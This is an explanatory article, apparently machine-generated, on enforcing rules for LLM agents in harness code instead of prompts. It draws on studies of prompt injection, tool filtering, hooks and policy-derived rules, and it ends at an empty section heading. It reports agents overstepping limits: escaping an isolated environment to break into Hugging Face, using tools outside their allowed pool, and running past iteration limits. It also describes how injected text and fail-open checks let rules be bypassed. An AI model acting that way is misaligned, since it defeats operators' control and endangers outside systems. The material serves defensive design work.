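# Enforcing rules for LLM agents in code instead of in the prompt

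## Agents, tool calls and the three strengths of a rule

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An AI agent is a program in which an LLM chooses actions, such as reading files, querying databases, sending messages or changing code, and ordinary software carries them out. Agents now work for long stretches without a person approving each step, and they must follow rules as they work. Many of these rules concern secrets, which are values such as passwords and access tokens that the agent must not disclose.

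An operator can put a rule for an agent in two main places. The rule can go into the prompt, the text that the model receives, as one sentence among others. Or it can be stored as data in the software around the model, where a program checks each action against it before the action takes effect. The two look the same from outside until something goes wrong, and then they behave differently because of how an agent works.

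### One task from start to finish

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the software around the model. The model proposes next steps, and the harness determines what the model receives and what it can do.

An online shop might use an agent for technical chores. The agent has three tools, which are functions that the model can call and the harness runs: one reads files, one queries the shop's database and one posts to the staff chat. The operator has a rule, "never expose the database password", and the password is stored in a configuration file. An employee asks the agent to find out why last night's sales report was empty.

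The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model will receive. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex sends a list containing general instructions, tool definitions, a description of the agent's permissions, the working directory and the user's message. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight it should have. A server then turns the list into a single prompt and converts that prompt into a sequence of integers, one for each token.

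The model generates new tokens from that sequence. They form either a reply or a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with named arguments. In the shop, the first tool call might name the file-reading tool and give the path of the configuration file. Generating this call does not read the file. As the Amazon engineer Brooker points out in *Agent Safety is a Box*, running a model does not do anything by itself; agents do things with tools.

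Next the harness reads the file, appends its contents to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. In the shop's case, the password is now in the context, and the harness sends it to the model again at every later step. The agent now has both the password and a chat tool, although nobody has attacked the system and the agent only looked where a careful technician would look.

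The loop repeats until the model produces text without a tool call, which the harness delivers as the reply. In a four-turn example from Anthropic's documentation for its agent-building toolkit, the agent runs some tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports in plain text. Larger tasks can chain dozens of tool calls. Bolin adds that a software agent's main output is often the code it changes, much more than its closing message. The password could therefore end up in a file or a chat post as easily as in a reply.

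### Where software can check

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents in data-sharing networks, calls the line between what the model has decided and what has happened the "execution boundary", and argues that enforcement is possible only there. In practice, the harness has control at four points on the path.

| Point | What the software has in hand | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
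| Before the model call | The assembled context and the list of tools on offer | Remove text, withhold a tool, refuse the request |
| Before a tool runs | The function's name and its arguments | Allow the call, block it, change the arguments, ask a person |
| After a tool returns | The result | Replace the result before it enters the context |
| Before a reply leaves | The text of the reply | Withhold or edit it |

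Anthropic's toolkit lets developers attach their own code to such points as hooks, which are functions that the harness runs when a given event occurs. A hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and arguments, and it can allow the call, deny it, rewrite its arguments or refer it to a person. If several hooks disagree, a denial overrides the other decisions. A hook that runs after a tool returns can replace the output before the model receives it, but it runs too late to prevent any damage the tool has done. In the shop, one hook could remove the password from the configuration file's text after the file is read, and another could block a chat post containing the password before it is sent.

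A check on the complete reply works only if the harness holds the text back until the model has finished. Many applications show the text while the model is still producing it, so half the password may be on the screen before the check runs.

When a check denies a tool call, the model receives the rejection as the call's result and, according to Anthropic's documentation, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. So a check has to withstand a series of attempts by a system that people use because it finds ways past obstacles. A gap that one attempt would probably miss is more likely to be found over twenty.

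### Why a prompt cannot bind the model

The roles in the prompt are closer to labels than ranks, although the operator's system message appears to rank above the user's. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that an LLM has no internal division between instructions and data. It only predicts the "next token" from all the text so far.

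Prompt injection exploits this. The term dates from 2022 and covers text from a user or an outside source that the model treats as an instruction against its operator's wishes. In David C's example, a recruiter's program asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate doesn't need access to the program, since it will read the CV anyway. Security people call this indirect prompt injection. In the online shop, a customer's delivery note in the database could contain such a line, and the query tool would bring it into the context.

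Engineers have met this problem before. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control commands on the same channel as voices, so a caller could operate the switches by whistling the right tones. The fix was a separate channel for commands, which became standard in the 1980s. Parameterised queries similarly ensure that a database engine never interprets a user's input as a command. David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent and may never have one. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without an enforced separation. The proof does not establish how rare successful attacks can become.

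Labels have only a weak effect. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary text in five different role tags and trained probes, simple classifiers that work on a model's internal state, to identify the tag. Because only the tags differed, the probes could learn only how the model represents a role. The paper found that writing style affects the same internal features as the tags and outweighs the tags when the two conflict, so text that sounds like an operator can gain an operator's authority.

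Training has made attacks much less likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test, attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% for attacks hidden in content that an agent processes. The hidden attacks, which matter most for agents, therefore succeeded about 75 times as often as the direct ones. An operator might accept such rates for a rule about tone of voice, but not for a rule that protects a password, because a single leak is enough to expose it.

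Solving prompt injection would not prevent every failure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. Models also break rules in their prompts when no attacker is involved.

Part of the reason is chance. A model samples its output, so the same task can go differently on the next run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this by running each task several times, taking the share of successes *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, of which consistency is one part.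 Newer models still vary in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on difficult programming tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on at least one of five runs for 36 tasks but on all five for only 15. This test measures skill and gives little direct evidence about obedience, but a model's compliance with a rule in its prompt depends on the same sampling.

Agents' failures to follow rules are only partly random. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which has agents act on behalf of patients over long tasks, a model that overlooked a required permission in one scenario usually overlooked it again when the scenario was run again. Agents that had read the guidance on consent still broke a permission rule in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for those that had not.

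Where a rule appears also affects how often models break it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the instruction, and in 32.2% when it was in an internal document. A harness that pressed them to finish raised these figures to 8.5% and 43.6%. Failure to see the rule explains almost none of this, since under that pressure 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in a tool's output. Violation rates for document rules under pressure also ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models, so an operator who switches models may change how often a rule is broken even if its wording stays the same.

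The wording of a prompted rule can affect compliance in unexpected ways. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied in every run when the rule was firmly worded, in only 34% of runs when the text mentioned a low penalty, and in every run under strong enforcement. A prompted rule may also drop out of the context. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may be lost. Hooks run outside the context, so summarizing does not affect them.

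### Prompt-only, code-checked and capability-bound rules

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined the code of 40 popular open-source agents and graded each rule by how strongly the program makes it hold. From weakest to strongest, their ordering is

prompt-only ≺ code-checked ≺ capability-bound

where the symbol ≺ means "gives less assurance than". The grades reflect who or what can break the rule.

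A prompt-only rule is one that the program gives to the model but never checks. In the shop, the system prompt contains the sentence "never expose the database password", and no software checks what the agent writes. The rule depends entirely on the model, the part of the system the operator controls least, so it fails whenever the model makes a mistake or injected text persuades it to break the rule.

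A code-checked rule is one that software enforces by checking for violations and blocking or changing them. Here the harness keeps a copy of the password and compares it with every chat post, file change and reply before any of them takes effect. The rule is then broken only if the model produces a violation and the check lets it through. Weng and colleagues write that such a rule fails only through a bug in the check, which is true only if "bug" is defined broadly. The check may cover some tools and not others. Anthropic's example hook protects a file of secrets from the two tools that edit files, but does not run when a shell command writes to the same file. The check may also crash. In Anthropic's toolkit, a crashed hook by default lets the call go on to the normal permission process, although developers can choose to have it block the call. Finally, the program may not act on the check's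 result. In Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, Weng and colleagues found that the policy engine denied a click but the dispatch code never read the denial.

A check can also work exactly as its programmer intended and still miss a leaked password, because the password was sent in a form that the comparison does not recognise. Some checks rely on another model's judgment. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safeguard that prompts a model to judge whether a tool call complies with policy and treats an empty or unreadable answer as approval. Code enforces the verdict, but the verdict is only as reliable as the model's answer.

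An agent cannot break a capability-bound rule because it never had the means to do so. The shop moves the password out of the configuration file and into a separate service, which opens the database connection itself and returns only the query's rows to the agent. Even an attacker who fully controls the model's output cannot get the password from the agent, because the agent doesn't have it. Weng and colleagues state that a rule of this strength "does not fail at all".

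That statement holds only if the capability is absent by every route. Their example of such a rule is a tool that the program never exposes to the model, but their findings show how this can fall short. Leaving a tool off the list removes it only if the harness also refuses calls to unlisted tools. Goose, a general-purpose agent, accepted tool names that it had not offered. In JARVIS, another of the 40 systems, the model chose a tool from outside its permitted pool in all five test runs, with no attacker involved, because it made up identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) closes this route by hiding forbidden tools and also authorising each call when it arrives.

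An agent's remaining tools can give it other ways to break the rule. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, but Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. Brooker, who favours strict control over which tools an agent can reach, adds in a footnote that those tools must not lend themselves to unexpected side effects. *Prompts Don't Protect* says that its proxy does not cover delegation, in which an agent with narrow permissions passes work to a second agent with wider ones. In the shop example, the agent might use the file-reading tool to find the password in an old backup or in the log of a failed connection. Whether a rule is "capability-bound" therefore depends on the whole system, which somebody has to inspect, and adding a tool can make the label false even if nobody changes the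 rule.

A rule's strength is also separate from how many cases it covers. The sentence in the prompt covers hints, partial disclosures and cases its author never thought of, though unreliably. The comparison in the harness covers only what its programmer could define. The separate service protects this one password but not a customer's address, which the agent may need to read to do its job.

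## How well prompted rules and coded rules hold

Prompt-only, code-checked and capability-bound rules can be ranked by how much assurance they give, but the ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. Several studies from 2026 quantify these differences. Their percentages shouldn't be compared directly because the studies measure quite different things, from a user's housekeeping habits to the length of an agent's run.

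### The same rules as text and as checks

*Getting Better at Working With You* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common annoyance: a coding agent acknowledges a user's correction, then repeats the mistake in a later session. The paper's system, TellOnce, turns such corrections into stored rules and checks the agent's later work against them where it can.

To find out whether the checking matters, Zhou and colleagues took 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. The transcripts contained 142 cases in which the user corrected something the agent had done. They turned 19 of these cases into test tasks, with 29 checks on matters such as leftover debug files, working procedure and style, and drew the rules from the other 123. The task prompts left out the preference being tested, so an agent could learn of it only from any rules the experiment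 supplied.

Six models did the tasks under five conditions. With no rules, they satisfied 31.6% of the checks, because agents do some of what this user wanted without being told. With all the rules in the prompt, they satisfied 55.0%. With only the rules relevant to the task, they satisfied 54.0%, so a crowded prompt does not explain the failures. With Mem0, a memory system that retrieves up to five stored notes for each task, they satisfied 42.5%. In the last condition, each rule had a test for when it applied and a verifier that the work had to pass before the agent could finish, and the models satisfied 70.1% of the checks.

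An average model satisfied about 9 of the 29 checks without rules, 16 with rules in the prompt, and 20 when those rules were also enforced. Adding the rules to the prompt helped more than enforcing them did. Because the enforced rules were also in the prompt, the experiment does not show how well enforcement would work alone.

The agents had usually registered the rules they broke. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that acknowledged a correction, or even repeated it in their plan, but then focused on the coding task and dropped the user's requirement before finishing. Other agents treated the preference as optional and left the user to fix the result. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern with rules in office documents.

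The 30% of checks that agents still failed show how much can go wrong between writing a rule and enforcing it. The system must first capture what the user meant, which in a separate test it did faithfully for 105 of 120 lasting instructions. Then it must notice that a rule applies to the task at hand. With 47 rules in the library, as in the diagnostic, it picked out 93.3% of the applicable ones, and with 497 rules only 80.0%. Its verdict can also be wrong: a checker that relies on a model's judgment misjudged 3 of 48 pieces of work. And after a correct verdict the agent still has to repair the fault. In the diagnostic it had three retries, after which the task ended and the system only logged the violation. (The component tests used other data, so their losses do not add up to the 30%.)

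Letting the task end after three failed retries makes sense for debug files, because most users would rather have untidy work than none. An operator protecting a password would let the task fail instead. The same verifier gives a much stronger rule in the second case, so the strength of a rule checked in code depends largely on what happens when the check keeps failing.

A later experiment in the paper separates the effect of selecting relevant rules from the effect of checking, using three simulated users and a fixed set of learned rules. On ClawArena, a benchmark of long tasks in which the information keeps changing, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one preference in 58.7% of rounds with all the rules as text, 55.5% with only the relevant rules, and 39.2% with checks and repairs. For Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 86.3%, 84.7% and 68.8%. Checking helped much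 less on a set of travel-planning tasks, where relevant rules as text already kept violations between 14% and 17%, and the full system reduced them by at most another 2.7 points. Task scores changed by less than one point. Results differed widely between the three users, with standard deviations of up to 19 points, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### Hiding the forbidden tools

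*Prompts Don't Protect*, a study by the independent researcher Rohith Uppala, tests rules under attack, whereas a preference about debug files tests an agent's diligence, because nobody is trying to make the agent break it. The study uses a registry of 507 tools in domains such as payments, identity and analytics, and 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool from a domain outside its role. Some tasks name the forbidden operation, some only imply it, some claim special authority for the request, and the rest lead up to it with a harmless first step. The model had to pick one tool from the 71 to 182 it could see.

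The table gives the share of tasks in which the model picked a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Tools filtered by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The range of 48.5% to 68.5% comes from the condition in which the models received no rule. *Subjects, Not Authors* cites it instead as the result of "prompt-only control", and the original study's abstract can be read the same way. The middle column shows the result for a prompted rule, with a system prompt that listed every permitted tool by name and forbade the others.

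The table shows that prompted rules can sharply reduce violations, but their main weakness is that an operator can't predict the effect from a rule's wording. One paragraph of prompt text cut Llama's violations by a factor of sixteen but did little for Qwen, a model of similar size. On tasks that only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen's violation rate rose from 52% to 58%. With 50 tasks in each group, that rise could be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst when the request claimed special authority, picking a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the allowlist.

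The zeros in the last column follow from the design. The proxy hides forbidden tools and checks whether each call is allowed, so no forbidden call can go through while both steps work. Running 200 tasks could have exposed a bug in the proxy, but the result is not an estimate of how often forbidden calls get through. In a local test, the proxy added a median of only about 1.5 milliseconds per request.

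The middle column probably overstates the danger for models that are free to decline, because the main test forced models to choose a tool and did not let them refuse or ask a question. In a follow-up, Uppala let the models choose whether to call a tool and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the allowlist in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of these cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Haiku may have been reluctant to call tools in general, since it completed only 19.3% of 140 legitimate requests under the same prompt.

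Filtering had mixed effects on legitimate work. It raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% with the allowlist in the prompt to 82.1% and lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, although the proxy never refused a permitted call. Uppala attributes the differences to the change in the list of candidates the model chooses from. All three models are small and the study tested only one wording of the prompted rule, so its rates do not reliably predict what a current frontier model would do, but the argument for the proxy does not depend on them.

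A proxy of this kind cannot protect data that comes back through a permitted tool. *Subjects, Not Authors* tested agents on a single tool whose results included protected values. Agents leaked values in 56 of 219 adversarial trials when only the prompt forbade it, and in 54 when a filter also controlled which tools they could discover. In the online shop, hiding the payment tools from the agent would not protect a password that the file-reading tool returns.

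### A limit in the program and a limit in the prompt

Some rules limit how long an agent may work and what it may touch. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of imposing such limits while translating a large particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. In both, one agent writes code and another reviews it, for up to five cycles. All runs started from the same version of the program, with the same plan and tests.

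CodeScribe, the team's own harness, enforces the limits in code. It caps the model calls in each phase, allows only two shell programs, protects certain files and rejects a tool call that has failed repeatedly. When it rejects a call, it returns an error message that the agent can act on. The other version ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an unrestricted shell and the same limits written into the prompt.

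Writing phases in the prompted version frequently exceeded their limit of 30 iterations, and one reached 67. No phase in the eight CodeScribe runs exceeded its limit, but as with the tool filter, this was almost guaranteed because the code stops the loop at the limit. The prompted result is more informative because a capable model ran to more than double the limit in its instructions, even though counting iterations is one of the easiest things to do in code. CodeScribe also shows the agent its iteration number and remaining budget at every step, which may help it finish before it reaches the hard limit.

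The effect on cost is less clear. With Claude Opus 5 in both harnesses, the CodeScribe runs completed 12 to 15 files each at about $1 per file, and the two prompted runs completed 15 and 13 files at $1.18 and $1.88 per file. The cheaper prompted run had an advantage because Claude Code had kept notes from an earlier run, including an instruction to skip a troublesome directory. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the order reversed. Each run completed three files, at about $2 per file under enforced limits and $1.12 under prompted ones. Dhruv and colleagues suggest that the restricted shell caused some of Sonnet's extra work, because every rejected command uses up an iteration. There was only one prompted Sonnet run, and it ended after a single cycle, so the reversal may not mean much.

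The study acknowledges that the comparison is also confounded, because the two versions differ in their underlying agent as well as in how they apply the limits. The difference in cost could come from CodeScribe's handling of context, for instance. The overrun of 67 iterations is harder to attribute to the agent, because any harness that enforced the limit would have prevented it.

In one incident from the logs, CodeScribe blocked an agent's command for filtering a table, and the agent did the same filtering with a short Python program, which the allowlist permitted. This was harmless and what the designers wanted. But the rule restricted only which programs the agent could start, so an allowlist that includes a general-purpose language leaves most of what an agent might do unrestricted.

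### What agent programs check, and what they need to check

Experiments like these compare a prompted rule with a check built carefully for the purpose, which differs from the checks in ordinary agent software. Weng and colleagues, whose grading of rules the previous section used, examined 496 call sites in their 40 open-source agents. A call site is any point where a program sends a request to a model and then uses the answer.

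They treat each call site as having a contract, an idea from the theory of program correctness, which writes it as

{*P*} *C* {*Q*}

Here *C* is the call, *P* is what must be true before it and *Q* is what must be true of the result. For an ordinary function, a programmer can show from the code that *Q* holds whenever *P* does. They can't show this for a model call, because the code does not determine the model's behaviour, so *Q* is guaranteed only where the surrounding program checks it. Weng and colleagues add the constraints that the program puts in the prompt, so a contract has parts before, within and after the call.

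The programs enforce 78% of the 5,017 constraints in their code, nearly all by checks and the rest by withholding a capability. In the prompts, however, 67% of the constraints are requests to the model that nothing verifies. Some of these could not be verified, such as an instruction to reason carefully. But 268 of them, spread over 27 systems, concern only form, and ordinary code could check every one. For example, TradingAgents, a system for financial analysis, tells its model to choose at most eight indicators from a list of exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

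Counting the existing checks cannshow whether there are enough, because the count doesn't reveal which checks are missing. A person who reads the code first also tends to accept its omissions. Weng and colleagues therefore needed to specify what each call site should guarantee without deriving it from the site's code. They divided the work among four AI agents with access to different information.

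A specification agent reads the code around an LLM call and describes the call's responsibility, its inputs and how the program uses its outputs. The description must leave out existing checks, so the agent tests whether each statement would stay true if developers replaced the current prompt format, parser and safeguards. A derivation agent receives only this description and works out how the call could fail and which constraints would prevent each failure. It may add a constraint only if it can give a concrete failure that would occur without it, the constraint rejects no legitimate behaviour, and the other constraints do not already imply it. An extraction agent, which never sees these expected constraints, lists the constraints the code enforces. A comparison agent then matches the expected constraints with the enforced ones.

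In the online shop, the specification for one call might be that the model chooses the next step in a technical task for a particular employee. That sentence alone implies that the model must choose a tool available to that employee. The extraction agent might report that the code checks whether the reply contains a well-formed tool call. The comparison would then record a gap. Asking whether the code checks the reply would not have revealed this gap, because the answer would be yes.

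The derivation produced 2,699 expected constraints, and the programs failed to meet 63% of them. For 39% of all expected constraints, the code checked only some values, conditions or paths. Another 15% had no counterpart in the code. For 5%, the program permitted what the constraint forbids, and for 4% it applied the constraint too late or too weakly. Although 82% of the 492 call sites had code checks both before and after the call, only 26 (5.3%) met their whole contract.

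The last two figures differ so much because most of the checks concern form. After a call, the programs extract usable text from the reply (557 constraints) and handle errors or retry (479), but only 114 constraints test whether a value belongs to a permitted set or range. The problem is clearest in constraints on the reply, where code checks 97% of those that exist, but 72% of those that should hold do not. For example, STORM, a system that writes encyclopaedia-style articles, asks a model for a yes or no on whether a topic is appropriate. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with exactly "No", so any other reply, including a refusal to answer, counts as approval. A survey that counts checks would still list this call site as guarded. Withholding a capability is the most secure way to enforce a rule, but also the rarest. Only 25% of the constraints that called for it were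 enforced this way, and developers had settled for a code check in 40% of cases and a sentence in the prompt in 8%.

An AI agent derived the contracts. Two reviewers independently checked every expected constraint without access to the code, and a third settled their disagreements. The reviewers flagged 48 specifications as too close to the implementation, but leaving those out changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. Other analysts might still have accepted somewhat different constraints, according to the study. The reviewers were also members of the research team, and all four agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

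The 5.3% also makes the problem look worse than it is. A typical call has about four expected constraints. If a program had a 37% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all four only about 2% of the time, so a low figure is almost inevitable given the 63%. Most gaps are also harmless to security. The researchers traced all 1,697 gaps through the code and set aside 83% because the gap arose before there was any reply, another check caught the bad value, or nothing important used it. That left 290 that someone could exploit in principle. In 114 of these, the missing constraint would have stopped or narrowed the attack. The team traced those 114 to 60 underlying defects, 38 of which caused problems in actual runs.

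Those 38 defects are the study's best evidence for moving rules into code. Small patches, from one line to 366, stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and a variation of it in 35. They closed 23 of the defects completely. Several of the others stayed partly open because the decision required judging meaning, which pattern matching cannot do.

### The case for prompted rules

Many rules have no reliable test. When Zhou and colleagues gave TellOnce 31 clearly stated rules, software could not reliably judge 19 of them from what it observes during a run, and the system correctly built no checks for those. Eight of the other 12 ended with a check that passed all its trial cases. That left about three quarters of the rules without a validated check, and for those the system falls back on guidance in the prompt. These rules were about working habits, and rules about secrets are probably easier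 to test. Still, an operator who deleted every uncheckable rule would lose most of what this kind of user asks for.

Prompted rules also gave most of the improvement in the studies that measured both steps, except with Qwen in the proxy study. In the TellOnce diagnostic, the rules in the prompt added 23 points of compliance and the checks added another 15. In the proxy study, the allowlist in the prompt removed 62 of Llama's 66 points, leaving 4 for the filter, but fewer than 12 of Qwen's 48.5. A prompt is also the only one of these measures that tells the agent what to do instead of stopping it afterwards, which avoids the rejected attempts that made CodeScribe's limits expensive for Sonnet.

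The model's judgment can stop attacks that a program's checks would let through. Weng and colleagues tested 60 defects, and 22 never caused trouble. In 15 of those 22, this was because the model or its provider's safety filter refused to produce the harmful value. The researchers warn against relying on this, because another model may not refuse. They also tested three patches that only labeled untrusted content in the prompt. One removed the harmful effect and one changed nothing. In the third case, the model had not misbehaved even without the label.

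The most striking figure in favour of prompts comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, several of its agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its assignment. Its August 2026 technical report on the incident says the rate "can drop to less than one-percent relative to baseline" with the harness and system prompt of Codex. The baseline is the same kind of test with the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses for research models. *Subjects, Not Authors* cites the report for its statement that a production harness and system prompt can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure "more than a hundredfold". CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's passage with "over 100x" and names ChatGPT instead of Codex.

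OpenAI calls the experiments behind the hundredfold reduction preliminary and gives no absolute rates, and "can drop" may describe the best of several results. The comparison also changes the prompt and the harness together, and the Codex harness includes a sandbox and permissions, so part of the reduction may come from code. The result does show that the same model can behave very differently in a different setting, and that an operator who neglects the prompt gives up an easy and possibly very large reduction in risk. The remaining risk depends on the baseline. If a model attacked outside systems in one run out of ten, a hundredfold cut would leave one in a thousand, and a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would still expect ten attacks a day.

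## How a rule is stored as data

To enforce a rule, a harness needs it in a form that a program can evaluate. The sentence "never expose the database password" doesn't specify which actions it covers, when to check them or what to do about a violation. People fill in these details from common sense, but a program needs them spelled out, usually as a short record in a configuration file that the harness loads.

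### The parts of a rule

Edictum, an open-source library that checks agents' tool calls, comes with an example rule that stops an agent from reading files likely to contain secrets. The rule is written in YAML, a plain-text format that pairs each field's name with its value.

| Part | Value in the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `block-sensitive-reads` | Names the rule in logs and denials |
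| Stage | `pre` | Runs the check before the tool runs |
| Tool | `read_file` | Limits the rule to calls of one function |
| Field key | `args.path` | Selects the argument to inspect |
| Terms | `.env`, `.secret`, `credentials`, `.pem`, `id_rsa` | Triggers the rule if the argument contains any of them |
| Exceptions | none | |
| Action | `block` | Stops the call |
| Message | "Sensitive file '{args.path}' blocked." | Tells the agent why, with the path filled in |

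Files named `.env` usually hold a program's settings, often including passwords, and the last two terms are typical of files that contain cryptographic keys. The tool and the field key set the rule's scope, and the terms are its condition. Evaluating the rule doesn't involve a model, so anyone can do it by hand.

Suppose the agent proposes to call `read_file` with the path `.env`. The function's name matches the rule, so the library searches the value of `path` for the five terms. It finds the first term and blocks the call before the file tool runs. The agent receives the message "Sensitive file '.env' blocked."

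Edictum's documentation for an earlier version uses the path `/app/config.json` as its ordinary case. The function's name matches again, but the path contains none of the five terms, so the condition is false. No other rule applies, and the tool reads the file.

The rule was applied correctly both times, but the second result may not be what the operator wanted. In the online shop, the password is in a configuration file. If that file had this name, the agent could read it, because the rule checks a file's name, not its contents. The same rule would block a harmless help page with "credentials" in its name. According to Edictum's documentation, an agent cannot bypass "a matched rule". This is true, but it does not cover how often the right rule matches.

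Edictum also has rules that scan a tool's output and can redact parts of it, so the shop could cover this gap by checking for the password itself in whatever text the file tool returns. Another type of rule limits the number of calls in a session, and another restricts the agent to an allowlist of paths, commands or internet domains.

Other rule formats have mostly the same parts. *Writing Rules*, the guide to one of them, also describes a severity level and a switch that turns a rule off without deleting it.

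### What happens on a violation

Cupcake (2025), a tool for coding agents from the company EQTYLab, can respond to an action by allowing it, allowing it with a warning, changing it, holding it until a person approves, or blocking it.

When a program blocks a call, the message it returns affects what the agent does next. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five small open models on customer-service tasks. Its system checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The study compared a bare notice that the call had not run with a message that named the failed rule and added a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. The fuller message cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated calls less often. The share of blocked actions that agents later completed after meeting the missing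 requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, though that increase could be due to chance.

Changing a call instead of denying it saves the agent a second attempt, but the changed call must still do what the user wanted. Sankar and colleagues took 252 denials caused by the value of an argument and had a program search for a small edit that the rules would allow. In 88 cases, the program found an edit and proved that the edited call obeys the rules, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of the edits sent a refund to the original payment method. Whether an edited call also fits the user's intention depends on a definition that the developers supply. The researchers ran the search only after the tasks had ended, so they didn't test whether it would have helped the agents.

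If a rule requires a person's approval, the record of that approval has to be as precise as the rule. In LeanGuard, each confirmation is tied to one exact action, its arguments and the current state of the data, and it can be used only once. For example, a customer's approval of one refund does not allow the agent to issue a larger one or to issue the same one twice.

Logging violations without blocking them lets an operator see how often a new rule would interrupt legitimate work before enforcing it. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran six leading models with Edictum in three modes: with no rules, with rules that only recorded violations, and with rules that blocked them. In the blocking mode, all six models leaked less personal data but attempted forbidden calls as often as before, so an operator still needs the check after it has been in place for a while.

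### Rules written by developers and drawn from policies

The simplest way to get rules is to have a developer who knows the tools write them. The developer can test a rule on sample calls before using it. Cartagena and Teixeira wrote 779 such tests for the functions that define forbidden actions in their six domains.

Many organisations already have their rules in policy documents, which lawyers and managers wrote for people. With *PolicyLLM*, compliance staff still write the policy, and the system turns it into decision graphs, which are networks of linked conditions. Before applying the graphs to a model's outputs, the system validates them with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. On a benchmark of policy compliance, PolicyLLM had a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.77, the best of ten methods. If those terms have their usual meanings,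 it missed 28% of what it should have found, and 23% of what it reported was wrong. This makes it useful for human review but weak as the only protection for a secret.

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a policy into paragraphs and has a model turn each obligation into a record. Each record lists whom the rule binds, which data and context it covers, its conditions and exceptions, what it requires, and which passage it came from. Splitting the policy into single sentences worked less well because a sentence often depends on a qualification in the one next to it, and rules extracted without that qualification lacked part of their scope.

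The system extracted 427 distinct rules from parts of the EU's AI Act, a US government framework for AI risk, the US health-privacy rule and Microsoft's standard for responsible AI. A model judged 58.8% of them testable, and the share ranged from 33.3% for the AI Act to 85.7% for the health-privacy rule. Only 50 of the 427 could be tested from a system's inputs and outputs, which are most of the information available to a check around an agent. Others need evidence such as configuration settings or written attestations.

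The system built by Datla and colleagues covered 55% to 76% of the passages in which people had found rules, but the average similarity between its fields and theirs was only 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Datla and colleagues describe the extracted rules as close to those of human annotators, which fits the choice of passages better than the content of the records. A person therefore still has to review the extracted rules. For LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues, a model drafted rules from written policies and people corrected them by hand. Three customer-service policies became 45 rules in 583 lines of code. LeanGuard's proofs guarantee that the program applies these rules correctly, but they cannot show whether a rule misstates the policy.

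*Policy-as-Prompt* starts from design documents and ends with prompted classifiers, so its rules have a traceable source but a model still decides each case.

### Rules learned from a user's corrections

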